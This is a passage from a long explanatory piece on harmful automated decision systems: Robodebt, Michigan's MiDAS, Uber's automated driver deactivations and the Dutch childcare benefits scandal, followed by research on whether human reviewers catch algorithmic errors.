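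This time the lawsuits forced the government to get proper advice. In March 2019 a government lawyer wrote in a draft opinion that Masterton had a good chance of winning. DHS took another five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaging was unlawful. Robert learned of the Solicitor-General's opinion on 29 October. On 19 November, eight weeks after DHS received it, he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Amato won her case by consent later that month.

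A class action began on the day of Robert's announcement. The 2020 settlement is usually valued at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was extra compensation. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of the payments were under A$300.

After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs, subject to the court's approval. The new compensation is more than four times what the government agreed to pay for the same debts in 2020, when the secrecy of its legal advice let it settle for less.

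### What happened to the people responsible

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. It sent some to the police, others to professional and public service bodies, and six to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate the six. Its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them, and the anti-corruption commission reconsidered its decision.

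In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings after interviewing or examining more than 40 witnesses. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of DSS, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert of DSS and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at DHS. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted, because key admissions they made to the commission are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

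Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the outcome cleared him of misleading the Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The two inquiries addressed partly different questions, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without acting corruptly. But the later inquiry also examined its own witnesses, so the Royal Commission's harsher view of Morrison's evidence is no longer the final assessment.

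A separate public service inquiry reported in 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor at DHS, Renée Leon, had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Campbell and Leon had already left their posts, so the available penalties had little effect on them.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. The first would have agencies give people a clear path to review, explain their systems in plain language and make the rules available to independent experts. The second would have the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit such systems. Another recommendation would restore the six-year limit on recovering debts, so that welfare recipients would not have to keep payslips for longer than other debtors do.

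### Benefit cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia has another largely automated system for people on unemployment benefits. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, a jobseeker who misses an appointment or doesn't apply for enough jobs has her payment suspended and can receive a demerit. Five demerits within six months can put her in a "penalty zone", after checks on whether her requirements are suitable. In that zone, the first failure without a good excuse costs her half a fortnight's payment, the second costs her a full fortnight's payment, and after the third her payment is cancelled.

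In 2022 Parliament made cancellation discretionary, so someone had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments, but the software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the software had cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without anyone exercising that discretion, and that these cancellations did not comply with the law. The employment department had paused such cancellations in July 2024.

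Far fewer people lost money than under Robodebt, and the evidence does not suggest that officials hid legal advice. The case is still worrying because the cancellation rule, unlike Robodebt's, matched the statute until the statute changed. An agency that automates a legal rule therefore has to check it again whenever Parliament amends the law. If caseworkers had made the decisions, they would at least have received new instructions. Some might have ignored them, but they would probably not all have repeated the same mistake for two years.

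### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

Michigan introduced MiDAS under Governor Rick Snyder, a former venture capitalist who had promised to run the state like a business. *Technology and Public Law* reports that the system cost $46 million and that the unemployment agency laid off staff. MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct.

The discrepancy often came from wages. Michigan employers report what they pay each worker in a quarter, but benefits depend on what the worker earns each week. Suppose a cook earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. He correctly reports no earnings for those eight weeks. His employer reports $6,500, which the software spreads evenly over the 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden $500 in each week he claimed benefits.

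The software then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether he had intentionally given false information and why he had believed he was entitled to benefits. He had ten days to answer. The questionnaire often went to an online account that former claimants had no reason to open because they had found work months or years earlier. If the claimant did not reply, or if the software treated an answer as an admission, it issued a finding of intentional fraud.

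A finding of fraud normally requires proof of what a person knew and intended. MiDAS had no evidence of this, only two numbers that did not match and perhaps an unanswered message. The cook or his employer might have made an honest mistake, or there might have been no mistake at all.

If the agency decided that the cook had wrongly received $2,400 in benefits, it could add a 400% penalty of $9,600, and he would owe $12,000 before interest. Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take their wages and tax refunds. Michigan's Auditor General found that many had never received notice.

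*Technology and Public Law* reports demands as high as $100,000 and about 1,100 bankruptcies. It is hard to know how many of the bankruptcies the demands caused, because unemployed people sometimes go bankrupt for other reasons. But a false debt of $12,000 could easily bankrupt someone who has just lost a job, and the fraud record made it harder to find work or rent a home.

Government Technology reported that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and also examined cases going back to 2007. A state lawyer disclosed the search of older claims at a court hearing, according to the Detroit Free Press article *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. A person could therefore be accused over a few weeks of benefits from six years earlier, long after throwing away the paperwork.

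### What the 93% error rate measures

The 93% error rate cited in almost every account of MiDAS comes from a review the state carried out with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, of which the state reviewed 22,427 and found that 20,965 were not fraud. That is 93% of the reviewed cases and 39% of all flagged cases, since the state had not yet reviewed the rest.

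In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reported a fuller review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
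| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The best estimate of the fully automatic error rate is therefore 85% rather than 93%. If the 40,195 cases include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the others. When an investigator had taken part, 44% of the accusations were false, which is lower but still very high. Investigators also received a different mix of cases, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their work.

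These figures measure wrong findings of fraud, not of overpayment. The agency said that in most reversals the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. An earlier breakdown, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment. The agency could therefore argue that MiDAS was fairly good at finding overpayments but very bad at judging intent.

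This argument has some force, but it relies on the agency's judgement of its own cases, and many of the people involved had never had a hearing. It also would not excuse the penalties. If the cook in the example had honestly misunderstood a rule, he would owe $2,400 rather than $12,000, so four-fifths of the demand would still be wrong. Appeals had suggested much earlier that many fraud findings were wrong. The Auditor General found that only 8% of the findings that people appealed were upheld, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

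WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency promised to refund $20.8 million. In May the agency had said that only 13% of the reversed cases involved a refund, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. The low share of refunds makes the financial loss look smaller, but a person with an unpaid fraud debt could still have ruined credit and risk losing wages.

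### The lawsuits in Michigan

Claimants sued the agency's leadership in federal court in 2015, in *Zynda v Zimmer*. In a settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed not to use MiDAS's automated fraud functions without human review, which made binding a change it had already made in August 2015. It also agreed to reverse certain findings and issue refunds. The settlement did not compensate people for lost homes or damaged credit.

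Jennifer Lord, a lawyer from Royal Oak, brought a second case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in the state courts in September 2015. The state argued that her clients had sued too late. A lower court agreed, because it counted the time limit from the date of the fraud notices, which many claimants said they had never received. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court instead counted the limit from the date the state took their money.

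The state then argued that nobody could claim damages from it for this kind of violation. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the argument in July 2022 and held that people could sue a state agency for money when it violated their constitutional rights. A $20 million settlement followed. The ruling matters beyond unemployment benefits because, without it, an agency that seized money unlawfully would have risked only having to refund it.

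Another group of claimants sued individual officials and the companies that had supplied or helped to build the system, including FAST Enterprises, SAS and CSG. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the claim that officials had denied people due process, meaning notice and a fair chance to respond before the state took their property. The officials had claimed immunity, which protects them unless they violate a clearly established right, but the court held that the right to due process was clear enough. The state paid the $20 million, and claims against individual officials and suppliers are difficult in practice because officials can blame the software and suppliers can blame the agency's instructions.

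### The same mistake about income

Both agencies divided a person's total earnings by the number of pay periods and assumed the person had earned that amount in each one. Michigan averaged over 13 weeks and Australia over 26 fortnights, and the longer period creates more false debts. The Australian woman who worked for exactly half the year would have had no debt if DHS had averaged her wages by quarter, because it would have found no earnings in the two quarters she spent on benefit. Quarterly averaging produces errors only when someone works and claims in the same quarter. People who lose their jobs often do, so Michigan still produced many false discrepancies.

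Australia's Robodebt made a larger error about income than Michigan's MiDAS, but MiDAS produced more serious accusations. Under Robodebt, the government generally claimed only that people owed money, although ministers' talk of welfare cheats made many of them feel like criminals. MiDAS classified people as having lied and multiplied their supposed debts by five.

An official could easily have found either error by asking employers for the weekly pay records behind a few dozen files and comparing the results. DHS went ahead with the scheme even though its own similar check in 2014 had found that 95% of the amounts differed.

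The agencies' incentives help explain why. A bank loses a little when it refuses a genuine payment, but a welfare agency that collects a false debt gains until someone makes it repay the money. An agency that considers only its own accounts would therefore pursue anyone who might pay. DHS had promised budget savings, and Michigan collected more than $60 million in four years.

### Who has to prove the debt

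Normally the party that claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt and MiDAS in effect reversed this burden of proof by requiring people who had received benefits to show that they did not owe the money. Dutch tax officials put parents in a similar position in the childcare benefits scandal.

DHS's lawyers defended the reversal. In 2018 Musolino told Leon that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time, and that recipients had the chance to supply better evidence. This argument has some merit, because the recipient knows when she worked and had a duty to report her earnings correctly. If she says nothing, the agency has to decide on the evidence it has.

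The Royal Commission answered that even the best available evidence must be capable of supporting the decision. A yearly total is almost no evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. If the agency has no other evidence, it has not shown that a debt exists, even when the recipient does not respond. Terry Carney, a law professor who decided several of these cases as a tribunal member, made the same objection repeatedly in 2017 and 2018.

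DHS could have obtained the records more easily than recipients could. It had the power to ask employers for them, but its 2014 proposal presented sparing employers this trouble as an advantage, so the work fell to recipients. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes demands for payslips and bank statements, and letters that gave no reasons and no phone number. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year. A casual worker with four employers might have had to trace a café that had closed years earlier, whereas DHS could have sent all four employers a standard request.

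Claimants in Michigan faced an even harder task, because a payslip cannot prove that someone did not intend to deceive. The cook could show when he had worked, but a person who had made an honest mistake on a form could only say that it was a mistake. Many had no chance to say so because they never saw the questionnaire.

### How the wrongs came to light

Both governments kept using their systems for a long time despite individual complaints. An appeal could cancel one person's debt and leave the rule in place for everyone else. This was especially easy in Australia, where the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security. When a recipient won, neither the public nor the next recipient learned why, and the department avoided a precedent by not appealing. The commission recommended publishing the important decisions.

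People outside the Michigan agency, including Steve Gray, an advocate for unemployed claimants, exposed its false findings, and the Auditor General documented them. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, then pressed for a review of every automated case. When the first results appeared in December 2016, he called the error rate "outrageous for any government program", according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The federal government helps to fund and supervise state unemployment insurance, so the agency couldn't easily ignore its questions.

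Governor Gretchen Whitmer, Snyder's successor, appointed Gray to run the agency in June 2019. He told Bridge Michigan that the small share of the state's jobless people who received benefits was no accident. This share had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. Laws that Snyder signed in 2011 had also restricted eligibility, so MiDAS is only part of the explanation, but fear of being accused of fraud may well have discouraged some people from claiming.

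Australia had an Ombudsman, a tribunal and two departments with their own lawyers, yet the scheme lasted until two recipients got their cases into the Federal Court. The Royal Commission then used its power to demand internal emails, and only these showed that officials had known about the legal problem from the start. Michigan stopped its fully automatic findings much sooner, after 22 months, but it held no inquiry on that scale, and the public knows less about who approved the design and what warnings they received.

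## Uber drivers deactivated by software

Between 2018 and 2022, software shut down the accounts of Uber drivers, some of whom had to sue the company in a foreign court to find out why. People accused through Robodebt or MiDAS could eventually turn to tribunals, auditors and legislators with authority over the agencies, but the drivers were dealing with a private company. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software make such decisions alone, and Uber has appealed.

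### From a signal to a closed account

Uber drivers receive passengers through an app and cannot work for the company without an active account. Uber's software deactivated accounts mainly for suspected fraud or poor ratings from passengers.

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to drivers' trips, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis of a Dutch court case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Repeated cancellations within a short time could suggest "cancellation fraud" (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Other signals were unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

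The software could record a detour or a cancellation, but it had to infer the driver's intention, much as MiDAS inferred fraud from a gap in wage records. A driver who takes a longer route may be inflating the fare, avoiding a closed road or following the passenger's instructions. The system suspended his account on suspicion, although someone at Uber could often have settled the question by asking him.

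Uber's software deactivated drivers when their average passenger rating, on a scale of one to five stars, fell too low. Suppose the threshold is 4.6. A new driver with 17 five-star ratings and three one-star ratings averages 4.4 and falls below it. A driver with 497 five-star ratings and the same three one-star ratings averages 4.98. Three angry passengers could therefore get the new driver deactivated but would barely affect the experienced one, even if both drive equally well. Passengers may also mark a driver down for traffic, a high fare or his accent.

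Uber temporarily deactivated drivers with low ratings, and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. Either way, the driver's income from Uber stopped at once. A driver who normally took in €900 a week through the app would lose all of it during a week's suspension and still have to pay for the lease and insurance on his car.

### Drivers go to court for their data

James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, two former Uber drivers in Britain, won a Supreme Court ruling in February 2021 that Uber drivers were workers with rights such as the minimum wage. They also led a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver who brought three cases in Amsterdam against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The drivers relied on their GDPR rights to see the personal data a company holds about them and to learn how it makes automated decisions.

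The first rulings were mixed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola had made automated decisions about its drivers. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier court finding of this kind about workers. But the court did not accept that Uber's deactivations were fully automated. Uber said two employees on its risk team had to agree before it deactivated a driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

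A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This was a default judgment, issued because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so it is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the question more closely and mostly sided with the drivers in three judgments on 4 April 2023. One was about four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. The court held that three of these closures were solely automated decisions. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated every case by hand, but it had not shown that this review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words Biber quotes. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber could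 not give examples or figures of drivers whom the team had contacted between a temporary suspension and a final decision. Uber also said in its privacy statement that it used automated decisions to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent.

The fourth driver lost because the court considered it plausible that a person had really judged the case. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and its message described the conduct in question, whereas its messages to the other three gave no specifics. The court found that Uber had failed to show that a person had meaningfully considered whether the other three were guilty of fraud, but it did not find them innocent.

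Uber also refused to explain its fraud checks, on the grounds that doing so would reveal trade secrets and help dishonest drivers avoid detection. But it could still have told drivers which of their trips looked suspicious. The court held that Uber had not shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate.

The other judgments were about how Uber and Ola assigned trips, set prices and rated drivers, and about Ola's "fraud probability scores". The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too. According to a legal commentary by Metikoš (2023), the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information.

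The drivers did not immediately get an explanation after winning their case. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The French complaint

The 2026 fine came from a separate case that began in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to the automatic deactivations, the information Uber gave them, and transfers of their data outside the EU.

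Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the investigation. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the CNIL forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which started its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. Under this arrangement, a company doesn't face a separate investigation in every country, but drivers in France had to wait for the Dutch regulator's decision.

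The complaint led to three fines. The first, of €10 million in December 2023, was for poor transparency. Uber's failings included giving drivers guidance on their data only in English, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). The second, of €290 million in 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. The authority decided the third fine, for the automatic deactivations, on 17 August 2026 and made it public four days later, more than four years after some of the suspensions.

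The Dutch authority and the Court of Appeal reached similar conclusions about different decisions:

| Reason | Temporary suspension | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | The authority found no human involvement | The court found three of four decisions solely automated because Uber had not shown meaningful review |
| Low ratings | The authority found no human involvement | The authority found no human involvement, which Uber disputes |

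The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. A suspended driver who has read only that Uber uses automated decisions can't tell whether software suspended him or what he should dispute. Drivers who didn't know that software had suspended them had little reason to invoke their right to have a person reconsider the decision.

### How the authority set the fine

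The GDPR caps fines for these violations at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The authority put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The fine was 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The published summary of the decision does not divide the fine between the automatic decisions and the failure to inform drivers.

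The fine was based on Uber's 2025 revenue, which was about three times its revenue in 2021, when the practices were still in use. The same percentage of 2021 revenue would have produced a fine of less than €300 million. Using recent revenue makes sense if the aim is to deter the company as it is now, but it also means that Uber owes more because the investigation took five years.

Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Such fines have also become a trade dispute. In April 2026, Reuters reported, a US State Department official called European fines on American technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU.

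### Uber's answer

Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, and that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber also said that it had ended the practices years ago. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

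Reuters reported that Uber denied ever having closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, cited Reuters for Uber's response but wrote that the company "no longer" did this, which implies that it once did. The dispute over permanent deactivations for low ratings is therefore still open, and the courts may have to resolve it from Uber's internal records.

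The figure of 126 is Uber's best argument against the fine. If it was typical of the five years from 2018 to 2022, Uber deactivated about 630 drivers for low ratings, and the fine comes to roughly €1.3 million per driver. But that calculation leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have affected many more people. The authority has not published a total either, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm.

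The argument that suspensions were brief is weaker. A few days without work matter a great deal to someone who pays rent from each week's fares, and a temporary decision can still have a significant effect under the GDPR. Uber has a stronger case for acting quickly when a passenger reports an assault than when its software flags a possible detour. For a suspected detour, Uber could usually withhold the disputed part of the fare while someone checked the route.

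On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirmed that Uber had appealed and that no court had issued a final judgment. Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. It has some reason for hope: according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of announced GDPR fines by value had been annulled or were under challenge.

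Even if the fine survives, the money will go to the Dutch state. Drivers who want compensation have to bring their own claims. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action. Another foundation, WIE International, has already sued over pay and the allocation of trips. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, the foundation estimates that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data now earn less per hour because of Uber's automated system, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. Consultants hired by the foundation produced this preliminary estimate, and no court has yet tested it.

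### A private company's power over drivers

When a city takes away a taxi driver's licence, it normally has to give reasons and let him respond, and he can ask a court to review the decision. Losing an Uber account can have much the same effect on his income. Yet Uber wrote the rules, looked for violations, decided whether a driver had committed one and carried out the penalty. Constitutions usually divide these functions among different bodies so that nobody can make mistakes that no one else can correct.

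One defense of deactivation is that Uber may choose whom it works with, just as a restaurant may drop a supplier, and that drivers can also leave. This defense is weaker when drivers have fewer alternatives. In a large city, a deactivated driver may be able to sign up with a competitor within days, although he cannot take his ratings with him. Where Uber has most of the passengers, he may have nowhere else to go, and he may still be paying for a car he leased to drive for Uber.

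The restaurant's supplier can also negotiate its prices and terms, which an Uber driver generally cannot. The UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers partly because Uber set the fares and used ratings to manage their performance. In most European countries, the law protects employees under similar control from unfair dismissal, but a self-employed driver can be under much of the same control without this protection.

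Drivers also had trouble finding out what the rules were. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation for officials in Minnesota, lists cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation, but in Europe the company's fraud software treated repeated cancellations as a warning sign. The two policies may be consistent, since a driver can cancel often without cheating, but drivers would need to know which cancellations Uber considered suspicious. Although publishing the exact criteria would help cheats, describing the kinds of conduct that can lead to suspension, with examples, would help honest drivers much more than cheats.

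Like a bank, Uber has an incentive to act on weak evidence. Uber loses little when it wrongly suspends a driver, because another driver nearby can usually take the next passenger, though a shortage of drivers would make it more careful.

The drivers' group DRA told TaxiPoint, a British trade publication, that "an algorithm does not write itself." It argued that a company with this much control over drivers could not blame the software when something went wrong.

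### Laws against dismissal by software

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with these decisions more directly than the GDPR does. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, including the brief fraud suspensions that Uber defends. The rule covers self-employed workers as well as employees. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

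The directive also tries to prevent the kind of token review that the Amsterdam court described. The people who oversee automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These requirements will cost money, because a platform that operates all night will need someone on duty who can suspend a dangerous driver. They will also slow some justified suspensions. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the suspicion is about a fare, but platforms will need to respond very quickly to reports of violence.

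Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August 2026 IO+ reported that this work was still under way across the EU. Spain's "rider law" of 2021 already presumes that delivery couriers are employees and requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions and access to work. It does not require a person to make every decision about a courier's account, so Spain also has to change its rules.

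In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar aim in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses using even harmless tools. Such a ban would rule out the fully automatic deactivations the Dutch authority described. It would do less to stop managers from approving whatever the software recommends, unless courts require evidence that they examined each case.

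To help app drivers, such a law must also cover independent contractors. Most app drivers in California are contractors under Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020 after Uber and other companies spent about $200 million on the campaign. The measure requires companies to state the grounds for ending a driver's contract and to provide an appeals process, but the companies run the appeals themselves.

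## What a human reviewer adds

Laws that forbid dismissal by software alone, like many other rules, rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state bills. But review can fail badly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials examined many of the files themselves, and tens of thousands of families still received demands they could not pay.

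### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a statistical model to choose which applications to check. Trained on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, the model gave each new one a risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

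An official opened a file knowing that it had been flagged as suspicious but not why. She could ask the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, but she could not check the reason for the suspicion. She might see a missing signature as an oversight in a file picked at random, but as fraud in one with a high risk score.

The greatest harm came from the repayment demands that followed. Parents had to pay part of the childcare fees themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €10,000 and should have paid €2,000 of its own, but could document only €1,800. The authority could demand the full €10,000 back over a €200 shortfall. Over several years, a family could owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials also classified many parents as having acted intentionally or with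 gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan.

### What the model did and what people did

The algorithm often blamed for the scandal only chose whom to check. A fairer model would have spread the checks differently, but the families it selected would still have faced full repayment for small errors. Many victims came to the authority's attention another way, through a fraud team that investigated childcare agencies and treated the customers of a suspect agency as suspects too. In 2014 the team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency, before anyone had assessed their individual cases.

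The tax authority interpreted the law as requiring full repayment. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld that interpretation for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and allowed smaller repayments, although Parliament had not changed the law. Until then, an official who thought a demand was absurd had little authority to reduce it. Officials also lacked the information that human review requires.

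The model was still discriminatory. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality both as one of the model's risk indicators and in its investigations of organised fraud. In May 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. The findings don't show how many families would have avoided a check if the tax authority hadn't used the data illegally.

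Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Almost 70,000 eventually applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and eventually formed another government with the same four parties.

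### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, is a common explanation for failures of this kind. Psychologists distinguish two forms: following a wrong recommendation, and missing a problem because the software did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to make people rely on software too much, while having to answer to others for a decision made them rely on it less. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a program's advice even when they can see that it is more accurate than human judgement.

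Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read about teachers and received a prediction that one would perform badly, which contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

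The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

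Selective adherence can make a system less fair than it was without review. Suppose software wrongly accuses 100 people from each of two groups. A reviewer who catches 60 of the mistakes in the first group but only 30 in the second leaves 40 false accusations in the first and 70 in the second, a gap that didn't exist before the review.

For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have recognised what the experiment was about and answered more carefully than they would at work. If the first explanation is right, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal.

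These experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. Participants could have relied too much on both, so the results do not show that people are good at spotting wrong predictions. Other studies have found that people do follow bad scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in which participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions because they anchored on the number. The same book cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

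Professional experience may not help reviewers much in catching discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from a program. Some received advice from a program designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time is unlikely to notice discrimination, since the pattern appears only across many cases.

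### Reviewers who caught mistakes

Child protection provides better evidence for human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

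Allegheny's staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could see when a score did not fit. The Dutch officials had only the parents' paperwork and a score with no explanation. Allegheny's staff could also choose whether to investigate, whereas the Dutch officials believed that the law determined the result once they had found an error.

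*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection workers used an algorithm's risk scores. The algorithm helped workers investigate Black children less often, particularly those with low scores, and the workers prevented some of the investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused. This result is more encouraging than those of the laboratory studies because it comes from real decisions, and it shows that workers and an algorithm can correct some of each other's mistakes. They can do this only if their mistakes differ. If the workers had learned their habits from the same records as the algorithm, they would probably have agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

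Reviewers of European passenger records rejected at least five of every six matches, removing many errors. They could compare a match with other records before anyone stopped the traveller. But in Michigan, many of the fraud findings were false even when an investigator took part. An investigator who saw the same averaged wages as the software had little reason to disagree with it.

### Green's case against required oversight

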